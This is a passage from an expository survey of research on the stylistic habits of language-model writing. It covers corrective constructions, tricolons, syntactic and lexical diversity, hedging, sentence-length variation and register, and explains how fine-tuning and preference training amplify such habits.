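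To see whether models write this way, the researchers gave them the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and asked for full papers. The original papers used "rather than" 1.1 times per 10,000 words, compared with 0.8 times for GPT-4o and 19.8 times for the much newer GPT-6-sol. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers after a critical review, it used "rather than" slightly less, but "X, not Y" rose from 12.3 to 17.7. Claude models also used "rather than" in nearly every paper, though less often than GPT-6-sol.

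Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" in human papers without knowing which year each came from. Almost none of the 2019 uses annoyed them, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses did, though they seldom agreed on which ones. A typical 2026 paper has about seven uses, so there is roughly an even chance that it contains at least one annoying use, which is close to what they found for each reader. Both judges had expected the recent uses to annoy them more, and this may have made them more alert to the construction in general.

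How often models use "not X but Y" and similar patterns, relative to people, also depends on genre. Boggia compared three Claude models with human texts in seven genres and found a difference in only two. In speeches, the models used these patterns 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, they used them less than people did, 1.3 times compared with 8.2. These results are tentative because the model samples were small, neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running seven tests, and the human speeches came from orators such as Lincoln and Jefferson.

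Automatic counts can also be wrong. When Boggia tested an Italian detector for "not … but", 82% of its matches in model text were real examples of the pattern, compared with only 17% in human text, where "but" usually had another function. If the English detector had the same weakness, the measured human rates are too high. The models' excess over humans in speeches would then be larger than measured, and their apparently lower rate in informal answers might partly be a counting error.

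The prompt can change the rate considerably. When Boggia added one line to Italian prompts telling Claude models to write affirmatively, the rate fell from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. A measured rate therefore applies only to a particular model, prompt and genre. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that the Graphite analysis of web articles found GPT-6 Astra using a broad family of corrective phrases at about 12 times the human rate. By contrast, Bakhshi's *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found slightly less self-correction in essays by four earlier models than in essays by human experts.

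### "Not only" and groups of three

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), frequent chatbot users explained why they thought a text was or wasn't machine-written, and 35.9% of their explanations mentioned sentence structure. The signs they cited included "not only ... but also" and frequent three-item lists.

The evidence that "not only" marks model-written text is modest. Its use in language-technology papers rose by about half between 2019 and 2026, far less than the use of "rather than" did. The pattern may have stood out more in text from the models those readers knew, or they may have remembered it because it is easy to name.

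There is stronger evidence that language models use more groups of three than human writers do. Bakhshi compared 75 model-written essays with 75 by human experts, from outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*. The model essays contained an average of 7.13 tricolons (sets of three parallel words, phrases or clauses), and the expert essays 3.73. The model essays were also longer, at about 105 sentences against 93, so they had about 1.7 times as many tricolons per sentence. Because experts still used nearly four per essay, a single tricolon is very weak evidence of who wrote a text. The experts used rhetorical questions more than twice as often as the models.

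### Two generations of models and the *New York Times*

If models favour the same constructions, their grammar should be less varied overall. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) tests this using Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG), a theory of syntax precise enough to run as a computer program. Its largest implementation, the English Resource Grammar, recognises 298 kinds of construction and about 1,400 lexical types (classes of words that behave alike in a sentence). It can parse about 94% of well-edited English.

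The researchers took opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* of late 2023 and early 2024 and had six base models write alternatives from the headline and the first three words. The journalists used a wider range of constructions than any of the models. They also differed more from one another than from the models, which resembled an average of many writers, so a journalist's grammar can be closer to a model's than to a colleague's.

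*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* repeated the exercise with articles from 2025 and six newer, instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o. One of its measures was the Shannon index, which ecologists use for the diversity of species:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of construction *i* among all constructions. If a text uses four constructions equally often, *H* is 1.39. If one of them makes up 85% and the others 5% each, *H* falls to 0.59. The Simpson index, 1 − Σ *pᵢ*², is the probability that two constructions picked at random are of different kinds. In the same example, it falls from 0.75 to 0.27. It depends less on rare constructions than *H* does.

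The journalists' scores hardly changed between the two periods. The older models used less varied constructions than the journalists, and the newer models were less varied still. However, the older models' lexical types were more varied than the journalists', while the newer models' were less varied.

The newer models also rarely wrote short sentences. Only 1–4% of their sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with about a third of the journalists' and a slightly larger share of the older models'. The newer models' sentences averaged 26 to 30 tokens, compared with 22 in the newspaper.

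Variety fell partly because the newer models used fewer names, dates and measurements. GPT-4o also hardly quoted anyone, so it rarely used constructions such as "critics said that". The researchers suspect that this reflects training against false statements. A model given only a headline would have to invent any quotations. Doing so raises an older model's diversity score but doesn't improve its reporting.

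Because the older models were all base models, the comparison can't show that variety falls with each new generation. The newer models were also prompted differently, with instructions to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences with no title or bullets. Those instructions alone could explain why sentence fragments fell from over 10% of the output to 2%. Reinhart and colleagues compared two versions of the same Llama model, and their results make instruction tuning a plausible cause of the narrower style. Testing whether one tuned generation is less varied than the previous one would require comparing tuned models with the same prompt.

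Writing can also become less varied across authors. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that online texts became more alike in their linguistic complexity after ChatGPT's release. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused this, but when models polished or rephrased human texts in the same study, the writing styles became more uniform.

### Disagreements about complexity and vocabulary

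Findings differ on whether models write more complex sentences than people. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* associates model use with more complex syntax, including more adverbial clauses and negations. However, the English Resource Grammar could parse over 98% of the news sentences written by most newer models, compared with 95% of those written by journalists. Parsing the models' sentences also usually took less time and memory.

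The two findings are compatible because a sentence can be long and still easy to parse. In "The company closed two plants on Monday, citing weak demand and rising costs," the participial clause adds to the length and the clause count, but the structure is regular. A clipped newspaper fragment may be short but hard to parse. Length doesn't explain the whole difference in parsing time. For sentences of 41 to 45 tokens, the program took an average of 52 seconds for the *Times* and 36 for GPT-4o. Some of the other new models were much closer to the *Times*, at about 50 seconds. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* also found small differences in scientific prose. Its features separated its groups of texts with a score of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

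In the 2025 comparison with the *Times*, each model had a narrower vocabulary than the journalists, but the models' vocabularies differed enough that the six together had a wider one. Between 5,300 and 6,200 dictionary entries appeared in the human sample but not in a given model's, while 2,000 to 2,700 appeared only in the model's. When the researchers pooled the six models and drew a sample of the same size, about 1,700 entries appeared only in the human text and 2,400 only in the models'.

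*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also finds that people use a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases than models do. Reinhart and colleagues, however, cite research that links the dense style of chatbots to greater lexical diversity. Both findings can be true if one measures diversity within texts and the other measures it across them. A model may avoid repeating a word within an essay but still use the same words in thousands of essays. GPT-4o, for example, uses "tapestry" in almost a quarter of its texts. A single use makes one text's vocabulary slightly richer, but using it so often makes the collection more repetitive.

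Differences in prompts probably explain some of the remaining disagreement between the studies, since Boggia's one-line instruction removed most of a habit and the two generations of news models had different tasks. It is unclear how much, because the studies that disagree also used different models, genres and measures.

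## Lists, hedging, even length and uniform register

Some habits show only in a whole answer, as in the example about community gardens. Asked how long to boil an egg, a chatbot may put a heading over six lines of text, restate the question in the first sentence ("The ideal boiling time depends on how you like your eggs"), give the times as bullet points with bold labels, and end by saying that a little practice leads to perfect results. A friend would answer the same question with "seven minutes". Headings and lists are useful in a manual, and a long report may need a summary, but these features become tells when the text is too short or too simple to need them.

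### Wikipedia's field guide

The most detailed catalogue of these habits is Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, which volunteer editors maintain to help one another spot undisclosed chatbot text. It gives phrases to watch for and dated examples from real articles, drafts and comments. As of October 2026, its list of the most common signs in new text begins with Markdown, the notation chatbots use for layout. Two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold, and a hash sign turns a line into a heading. Wikipedia uses a different notation, so pasted Markdown leaves stray symbols in the article. These symbols are good evidence of a chatbot on Wikipedia but almost none on a programming forum, where people type Markdown themselves.

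Many of the guide's examples are claims of importance that add no information and would fit almost any similar subject if the name were changed. According to an edit from September 2024, the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute marked "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". In another edit, the Spanish respelling of a Philippine town's name showed "the enduring legacy of the community's resistance". A third presented news reports of incidents near an Adelaide pancake restaurant as proof that the restaurant was well known, and cited a reference that did not exist.

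The editors think this happens because models tend to produce what is statistically common. Models replace a specific fact, such as that someone invented the first train-coupling device, with praise that would suit many famous people. The editors offer no measurements, but *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* reports a count that fits their explanation. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in its large collection of model text and 870 times in its large human collection. These raw counts are comparable only if the two collections are about the same size.

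The guide is useful for choosing what to count and for estimating roughly when a habit appeared. For example, the stock emphasis on media coverage is more common in text from tools released in 2025 or later. But the guide can't supply rates, because editors record what they notice, and nobody counts how often the same phrases occur in human articles or how many model-written articles lack them. Editors also rarely have proof that a chatbot wrote a passage, and may have concluded it from the same signs they list.

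Wikipedia lets editors quickly delete a page as machine-generated only on the most objective signs. The other signs are not enough on their own. In its guide, Wikipedia also asks people not to treat the signs as the problem to fix. For example, removing the bold type from an article with invented references makes the article look better and the references harder to find.

### Openings and endings

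Measuring these habits requires texts that keep their layout and endings, which researchers often remove. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, discarded every sentence without a verb for most of their measures, which would delete most headings and many list items. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, cut all texts at about 400 tokens, which removed the endings of longer texts.

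Ju and colleagues did read some complete articles. They gave models the beginnings of Wikipedia and news articles, asked for the rest, and noticed that Llama 2 tended to finish with a summary and a value judgement. Its article on the letter A ended with the claim that A is "an important and versatile letter in the English language". A news item about a local production of *Mary Poppins* ended with a plea not to miss it. They didn't count such endings, though, and they had asked for at least 700 words on each Wikipedia topic, which encourages padding.

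Bakhshi counted summary endings in the essays mentioned earlier, 75 from each group. Of these, 57 by models, 50 by experts and 52 by non-experts ended by drawing the argument together. The difference could easily be due to chance. Argumentative essays usually end this way whoever writes them, so a summary ending is weak evidence of who wrote an essay. It is probably better evidence in an encyclopedia article, which normally has no conclusion.

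The groups differed more clearly in how often they left the question open. The models did so in 18 essays, the experts in 2 and the non-experts in 6. Bakhshi suspects that a phrase like "remains an open question" has become a stock ending too. But the prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may explain some of the open endings.

Models may leave most of their traces in a document's introduction and conclusion. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,619 data-analysis reports from one university course between 2021 and 2025. The students' style moved towards that of chatbots, most of all in the first and last fifths of the reports, which roughly match the introduction and conclusion. Students may ask for help with these parts because they find them the hardest to write. The reports also became more like articles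 by professional statisticians, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that a model wrote them.

### Do models hedge more?

People often complain that chatbots hedge everything. In linguistics, a hedge is an expression that makes a statement less definite or shows how far the speaker is committed to it. Compare two invented sentences:

> Judging by two small trials, the drug may shorten the illness by a day.

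> While the drug shows promise, it is important to note that every patient is different.

The reader learns from the first sentence how strong the evidence is. The second sounds just as careful but would be true of any drug. Readers who object to hedging in chatbot answers may have seen mostly the second kind.

Studies that count ordinary hedging words tend to find more of them in human writing than in model writing. Colando and colleagues cite three in which people used more words like "might" and "should", which express how certain or committed a writer is. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers. The people used hedging terms about 40% more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 did. Persuaders have a reason to sound certain, so the rates may not apply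 to everyday answers, but both groups had the same task.

Bakhshi counted the two kinds separately. "Genuine" markers include words such as "may" and phrases that limit a claim or point to its evidence. "Performed hesitancy" covers remarks on how complex a matter is, and other phrases that sound uncertain without saying what the uncertainty is about. Per 100 sentences, the essays contained:

| Marker | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
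|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine uncertainty | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hesitancy | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Both | 34.0 | 24.0 | 35.6 |

Counting both genuine expressions of uncertainty and empty hedges, the models hedged about as much as experts and about 50% more than non-experts. They expressed genuine uncertainty less often than experts but more often than non-experts, and they used empty hedges about twice as often as either group.

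A language model assigned the labels, and Bakhshi did not systematically check them against human judgement. The instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty is also a problem here. Bakhshi thinks it increased the genuine markers and reduced the performed ones, but a model that has to mention uncertainty might just as easily use a stock phrase.

Even when a word like "may" is a real hedge, it does not necessarily mean the model is uncertain, because a model can hedge about something it would answer correctly every time. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that models often express uncertainty in ways that do not reliably match how certain they are.

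Wikipedia's examples show hedging combined with claims of importance. A draft about an early aircraft engine says the engine "saw only limited application" but still places it in the broader history of aviation. An article on a fish from Lake Malawi says nobody has assessed its conservation status, then lists threats that "could potentially impact" it.

An essay can also take no side overall, even if its individual sentences don't hedge. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among those who had no access. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have used it more.

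### Evenness of length

Model prose can feel monotonous because its sentences are too similar in length. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures this. It is the standard deviation of the sentence lengths divided by their mean:

CV = *s* / *x̄*

Here are two invented passages of five sentences and 50 words each:

> The bakery opens at six and sells bread until noon. Most customers arrive early because the rolls are still warm. The owner learned the trade from her uncle in Lyon. She plans to open a second shop next spring. Her neighbours hope that the prices will stay the same there.

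> The bakery closed. Nobody on our street had expected it, because the queue still reached the bus stop on Saturdays and the bread was good. The owner had simply grown tired. She told us she had got up at three every morning since she was nineteen. I miss the rolls.

Both passages average 10 words per sentence. The sentence lengths in the first are 10, 10, 10, 9 and 11. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.4, so the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.63 and the CV is 0.06. The lengths in the second are 3, 22, 6, 15 and 4, which give an average squared distance of 54, a standard deviation of 7.35 and a CV of 0.73. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) uses this calculation for "burstiness", which is covered in a later section on detectors.

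Ju and colleagues compared sentence lengths in millions of human and model texts. The averages were close. News articles had 24.6 words per sentence, and the models' versions had between 23.9 and 27.7. The spread differed more, with all the models producing less varied sentence lengths and fewer very long sentences in news, Wikipedia articles and simple Reddit-style explanations. The effect was weakest in the Reddit-style explanations. In the *New York Times* comparison described earlier, however, newer models hardly used short sentences.

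People also vary more from one text to the next. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) measured how much various features changed over time within series of texts. Using only these measures of variation, a classifier could tell human series from model series with 93% accuracy. Always guessing "model" would have been right 75% of the time. The most useful clue was how much the average sentence length changed between texts.

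The table below gives CVs for whole texts, calculated in the same way from the means and standard deviations published in three studies. For news and Wikipedia, Ju and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates from word and sentence length how many years of schooling a reader needs. *LLM or Human?* (2026) measured the length of research abstracts, and *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) measured the length of short texts.

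| Measure | Writer | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading grade, news | Human | 12.6 | 8.2 | 0.65 |
| Reading grade, news | Llama 2 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| Reading grade, news | Llama 3.3 | 13.8 | 3.2 | 0.23 |
| Reading grade, Wikipedia | Human | 10.8 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Reading grade, Wikipedia | Llama 2 | 12.4 | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| Words, abstracts | Human | 189 | 52 | 0.28 |
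| Words, abstracts | Model, written from scratch | 175 | 47 | 0.27 |
| Words, abstracts | Model, rewriting a human one | 143 | 21 | 0.15 |
| Words, short texts | Human | 273 | 33 | 0.12 |
| Words, short texts | Models | 466 | 89 | 0.19 |

The measured gap for news is probably too large, because the researchers calculated reading grades on uncleaned web pages, and a few pages of links or tables can have absurd scores. The smaller gap for Wikipedia is more believable.

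Whole texts by models are not consistently more even in length than human ones. Abstracts that a model wrote from scratch varied about as much as human ones, while abstracts it rewrote were much more alike in length. In the last comparison, the models varied more than the people. The shortest human text had 247 words and the average was 273, which would fit writers stopping soon after they reached a required minimum. The length requested in the prompt also affects how much models write. When Ju and colleagues asked for at least 700 words on a Wikipedia topic, the models averaged between 821 and 1,076. When they asked for at least 100 words for a Reddit answer, the averages were between 191 and 311.

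*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model-written research papers had shorter paragraphs and sentences than human-written ones, and were shorter overall. Short paragraphs can still vary a lot in length, so this finding doesn't show whether the models' paragraphs were more even.

Bakhshi measured how evenly rhetorical devices are spread through an essay. The score is 1 if every stretch of up to 50 words contains the same number of devices, and it approaches 0 if they are all in one place. Models averaged 0.75, non-experts 0.70 and experts 0.67. Experts seem to concentrate these devices somewhat more than models do, although an essay can also score higher just because it contains more of them.

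### Uniform register

A register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as texting a friend or writing to a court. Language models adjust their register less than people do, and they tend towards dense, impersonal prose with many nouns.

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, had the old ChatGPT-3.5 write college essays and Wikipedia entries on the same topics as human ones. They compared how the texts used 27 common words, such as "the" and "not", which reflect grammar more than subject. Human essays and encyclopedia entries differed clearly on the main dimension of variation. With one prompt, ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable from each other on that dimension, and both were closer to human encyclopedia entries than to human essays. Within each genre, however, ChatGPT's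 texts varied about as much as texts by many different people, so the model could vary its style but did so with little regard to genre.

Milička and colleagues compared continuations by 16 models with the original British texts on six dimensions that Biber derived from his features. One dimension runs from "involved" writing, with many uses of "I", "you" and present-tense verbs, to "informational" writing, which has many nouns. Most models wrote continuations that were more informational than the originals. Another dimension runs from references that depend on the situation, such as "she left it there yesterday", to explicit ones that name the person, object and place. Every model used more explicit references than the originals did, often much more explicit. The models imitated narrative style much more easily.

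For each dimension *d*, the benchmark divides the average difference between human and model texts by a standard error, which comes from the differences between the two halves of the human texts:

*b_d* = mean difference / SE of the human differences

A model's overall score is the length of the vector formed by its six values, so 0 would be a perfect match. In Czech, for which the researchers used eight dimensions, the best model scored about 40, and the worst models in English barely exceeded that. Because a standard error shrinks as the sample grows, the scores are good for ranking models but don't show how odd a single text would seem to a reader.

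Instruction tuning also pushed GPT-3.5's fiction further from the genre's usual style than it pushed its journalism or academic prose, which were already informational. A uniform style is therefore easiest to notice in genres it fits poorly, such as fiction.

Conversation is an extreme case. Nieth and colleagues tested seven open instruction-tuned models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. Their prompts described the situation and topic but included no human text to continue. They represented each text by 67 of Biber's features and compared collections of 600 texts using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

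MMD² = average similarity within the human texts + average similarity within the model texts − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both collections come from the same distribution, the result is close to 0. Two samples of human texts from the same register almost never differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model's texts differed from human texts by more than this in every register. The gap was by far the largest in conversation, where all seven models wrote in a less involved style than real speakers. Inventing a transcript is an unusual task for a chatbot, so this may overstate how stiff it would be when actually chatting. Larger models were not consistently closer to human writing.

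The models' texts also varied less than the human ones in four of the five registers, although two of the models matched the human level in academic writing. In the fifth register, conversation, the models' texts varied more than the human ones.

Recent models still string nouns together, even when they chat. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine of them, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. One of the chats contained the phrase "horror movie soundtrack generator", four nouns in a row. Most of the models used such strings in conversation more often than people do, but the human comparison came from film and television subtitles, which scriptwriters make easy to follow.

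The researchers therefore also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. Stacked nouns generally became rarer in chat and coding sessions, which means simpler wording was available. In essays, their frequency changed little for most models. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives the clearest evidence of the style's impersonality. The model-written essays on money and happiness lost half their pronouns, as described earlier, and replaced arguments from personal experience with statistics and logic. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without help. Those who used the model only for information or advice wrote much like the people without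 access.

### Asking for a different style

Instructions seem to work well against habits that are easy to name, such as titles and bullet points in the news comparison or "not X but Y" in Boggia's test.

They work less well against register. Nieth and colleagues showed the models up to three human texts as examples. This usually helped only a little, and no model reached the human range in any register. The small Llama 8B model improved greatly in stories and news, but in conversation it did better with one example than with two or three. Nieth and colleagues also changed the order, tone and formality of the conversation prompt. The models' distances from human text changed somewhat, but their ranking stayed the same.

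A different prompt made ChatGPT-3.5's essays and encyclopedia entries differ more from each other, but still less than human ones do. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, giving models the earlier texts in a series did not restore the missing variation, and the classifier remained about as accurate.

Asking for restraint doesn't help much either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60%, not much more than in the minimal edits described earlier. Some edits meant to fix only grammar also changed the essay's conclusion.

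The base version of Llama 3.1, which received no instruction about style, came closest to human style in the English benchmark by Milička and colleagues.

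## Why training produces these habits

A chatbot's style could come from its initial training text, the example answers used in fine-tuning, preference training, or older models' output, which appears in all three. Researchers can trace a habit by searching training text for it, comparing versions of a model saved before and after each stage, or testing whether people prefer answers that contain it. The developers of the best-known chatbots publish neither their training data nor their intermediate versions, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open models such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The network's design alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama share the same design but write differently.

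### Pre-training text

Pre-training text alone is unlikely to explain why models overuse "delve". For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 focal words in four large collections of text. "Delves" occurred 183 times per million words in the abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for them, compared with 3.2 in preprint abstracts, 0.8 in a collection of mostly news text, 0.5 on Wikipedia and 0.3 in PubMed. OpenAI may have trained on some other source where the word is more common, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

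Pre-training supplies much of the raw material. Most of the grammatical templates in OLMo's output also occur in its pre-training data, as described earlier, and pre-training also seems to supply many of the short answers that chatbots favour. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. For "Name a tree", 95% of the answers were "oak", and for "Pick a word", 46% were "serendipity". Parikh then compared the probabilities that four base models gave to about six popular answers per category. The chatbots' favourite ranked first in 56–68% of categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17% by chance.

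Word frequency explains little of this agreement. When Parikh asked for a vegetable, 92% of the 828 answers were "carrot" and only 4 answers were "potato", although "potato" is the more common word.

Freeburg (2026) proposes in *The Last Fingerprint* that chatbots' long dashes also begin in pre-training. Much of the well-organised text on the web is in Markdown, which uses hyphens and rows of dashes to mark list items and section breaks. Freeburg thinks models learn from this text to mark boundaries with dashes, and keep doing so when a user rules out headings and bullets because a long dash is also ordinary punctuation. The base version of a small Llama model produced 28 headings, bullets and similar features across ten samples, so the layout habit probably begins before any chat training.

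The evidence on dashes is weaker. The same base model used 0.49 per 1,000 words, well below the average of 3.23 in eight human essays that Freeburg measured. Llama's instruction-tuned version used none, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62. If the base models behind these chatbots were similar, later training must have caused the difference in dash use.

### Fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the example answers, including any stock phrases they contain. To see how much each stage matters, Parikh gave the 96 prompts to saved versions of three open models. This table shows how often they gave the answer most popular among the 105 chatbots:

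| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference in all three. Part of the jump occurs because a base model often fails to answer the question, so Parikh also compared the probabilities of the popular answers directly. The larger OLMo model ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning. But the favourite's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthened an existing tendency.

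"Serendipity" is an exception. The larger OLMo model never picked it before fine-tuning and picked it in 14% of trials afterwards, although only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word. In the examples that teach the model to use software tools, an invented random-word tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. These examples are a plausible source, but there are too few to be sure. Preference training then reduced the rate to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

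The choice of examples also affects how varied a model's answers are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three versions of OLMo 3 built from the same base model, using 16 answers to each prompt to measure how much the answers differ in meaning. The reasoning version, whose fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. The ordinary chat version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in preference training. However, the developers built the chat version on top of the fine-tuned reasoning version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

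The developers of a third set of models skipped fine-tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and code. These models kept 93% of the variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning made answers more or less varied depending on the model and the data.

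The content of OLMo's output became less varied, but the range of words stayed the same or even grew, so the models wrote much the same things in different words. Developers have a reason to accept this, because an automated judge preferred the fine-tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Fine-tuning can therefore pass on a habit very effectively, but that leaves open why the examples contained it.

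### Juzek and Ward's experiments on preference training

For preference training, raters choose the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons to adjust the chatbot without a separate reward model.

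In 2024, Juzek and Ward tested whether chat training had moved Llama 2 towards ChatGPT's style. They gave its base and chat versions 10,000 human abstracts and the ChatGPT versions of them, and calculated per-word entropy, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable:

| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |

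The drop in entropy from 1.633 to 0.886 is weak evidence by itself, because the chat version had lower entropy for both kinds of text. The comparison between the two kinds is stronger evidence. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones for the base model but clearly more predictable for the chat version, which suggests that Llama's chat training moved it towards the style of another company's chatbot. However, the effect was much weaker in Llama 3, whose chat version scored 1.174 for human abstracts and 1.165 for ChatGPT's. The measure also covers whole texts, so it can't isolate the focal words. The chat version had gone through fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the shift may not be due to RLHF alone.

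Juzek and Ward then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without focal words. After exclusions, 607 ratings of these pairs remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). In half the pairs, one abstract had a form of "delve" in its first sentence, and participants tended to reject it, perhaps because they had heard that ChatGPT overuses the word. In the other pairs, they very slightly preferred the abstracts with focal words, but that difference could also easily be chance. The design also put the focal words at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to include them, and a word like "surpasses" makes an abstract worse if the study doesn't compare anything.

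Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, fixed several of these problems. They began by giving the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and comparing the continuations. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's, and the verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 and 124.9 times. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

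They next had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, without telling it which words to use. They scored each version by its words, giving the most weight to words whose use increased most from the base model to the tuned model. They discarded every version that contained any of the 21 focal words, because participants might recognise them, and then chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores.

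AI companies recruit many raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. They excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the version with more of the identified words.

This result is statistically significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but that test treats all ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. A second analysis in the paper allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The paper calls this second result highly significant too, but it bases that on a test of whether the share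 differs from zero, when it should have tested for a difference from 50%. The preference is plausible, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

The participants also didn't like all the words equally, choosing the word-rich version 46.6% of the time if it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time if it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, so it needs a new test. Some other feature of the word-rich abstracts may also have appealed to people. Comparing Llama's base and tuned versions can't separate the effects of preference training from those of fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward consider fine-tuning an unlikely source of the words, but Parikh's results make that harder to assume.

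If raters do like these words, it isn't clear why. The journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that "delve" is more common in the English of countries where many raters live, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward had checked this in their first study, using the International Corpus of English, and none of the many national varieties it covers stood out. But most of the national samples have only about a million words, in which a word as rare as "delve" might occur once or not at all, so the check could only have found a very large difference. It also measured how people write, and raters may well like words in an answer that they would never use themselves.

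Juzek and Ward offer two other possibilities. Models may be speeding up a generational change in word use, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Or hurried raters may take certain words as a sign of quality when they skim an unfamiliar text.

### How a slight preference can grow

A preference of 52.4% seems far too small to make "nuanced" more than 80 times as common. Preference training can magnify it, though. In a standard form of RLHF, the developer tries to maximise

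average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. With it, the ideal new model gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to its old probability times a factor that depends on its reward *r*(*y*):

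*p*_new(*y*) ∝ *p*_old(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

For any two answers A and B, the constant of proportionality cancels out:

*p*_new(A)/*p*_new(B) = *p*_old(A)/*p*_old(B) × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward, and a smaller β makes the factor larger.

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters choose A over B is 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))), where *r* is the reward. If raters choose A 52.4% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds that the model writes A rather than B by exp(0.096/0.05), or about 6.8. A model that wrote A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time before this training would write A 43% of the time afterward. With β = 0.1, the factor would be 2.6.

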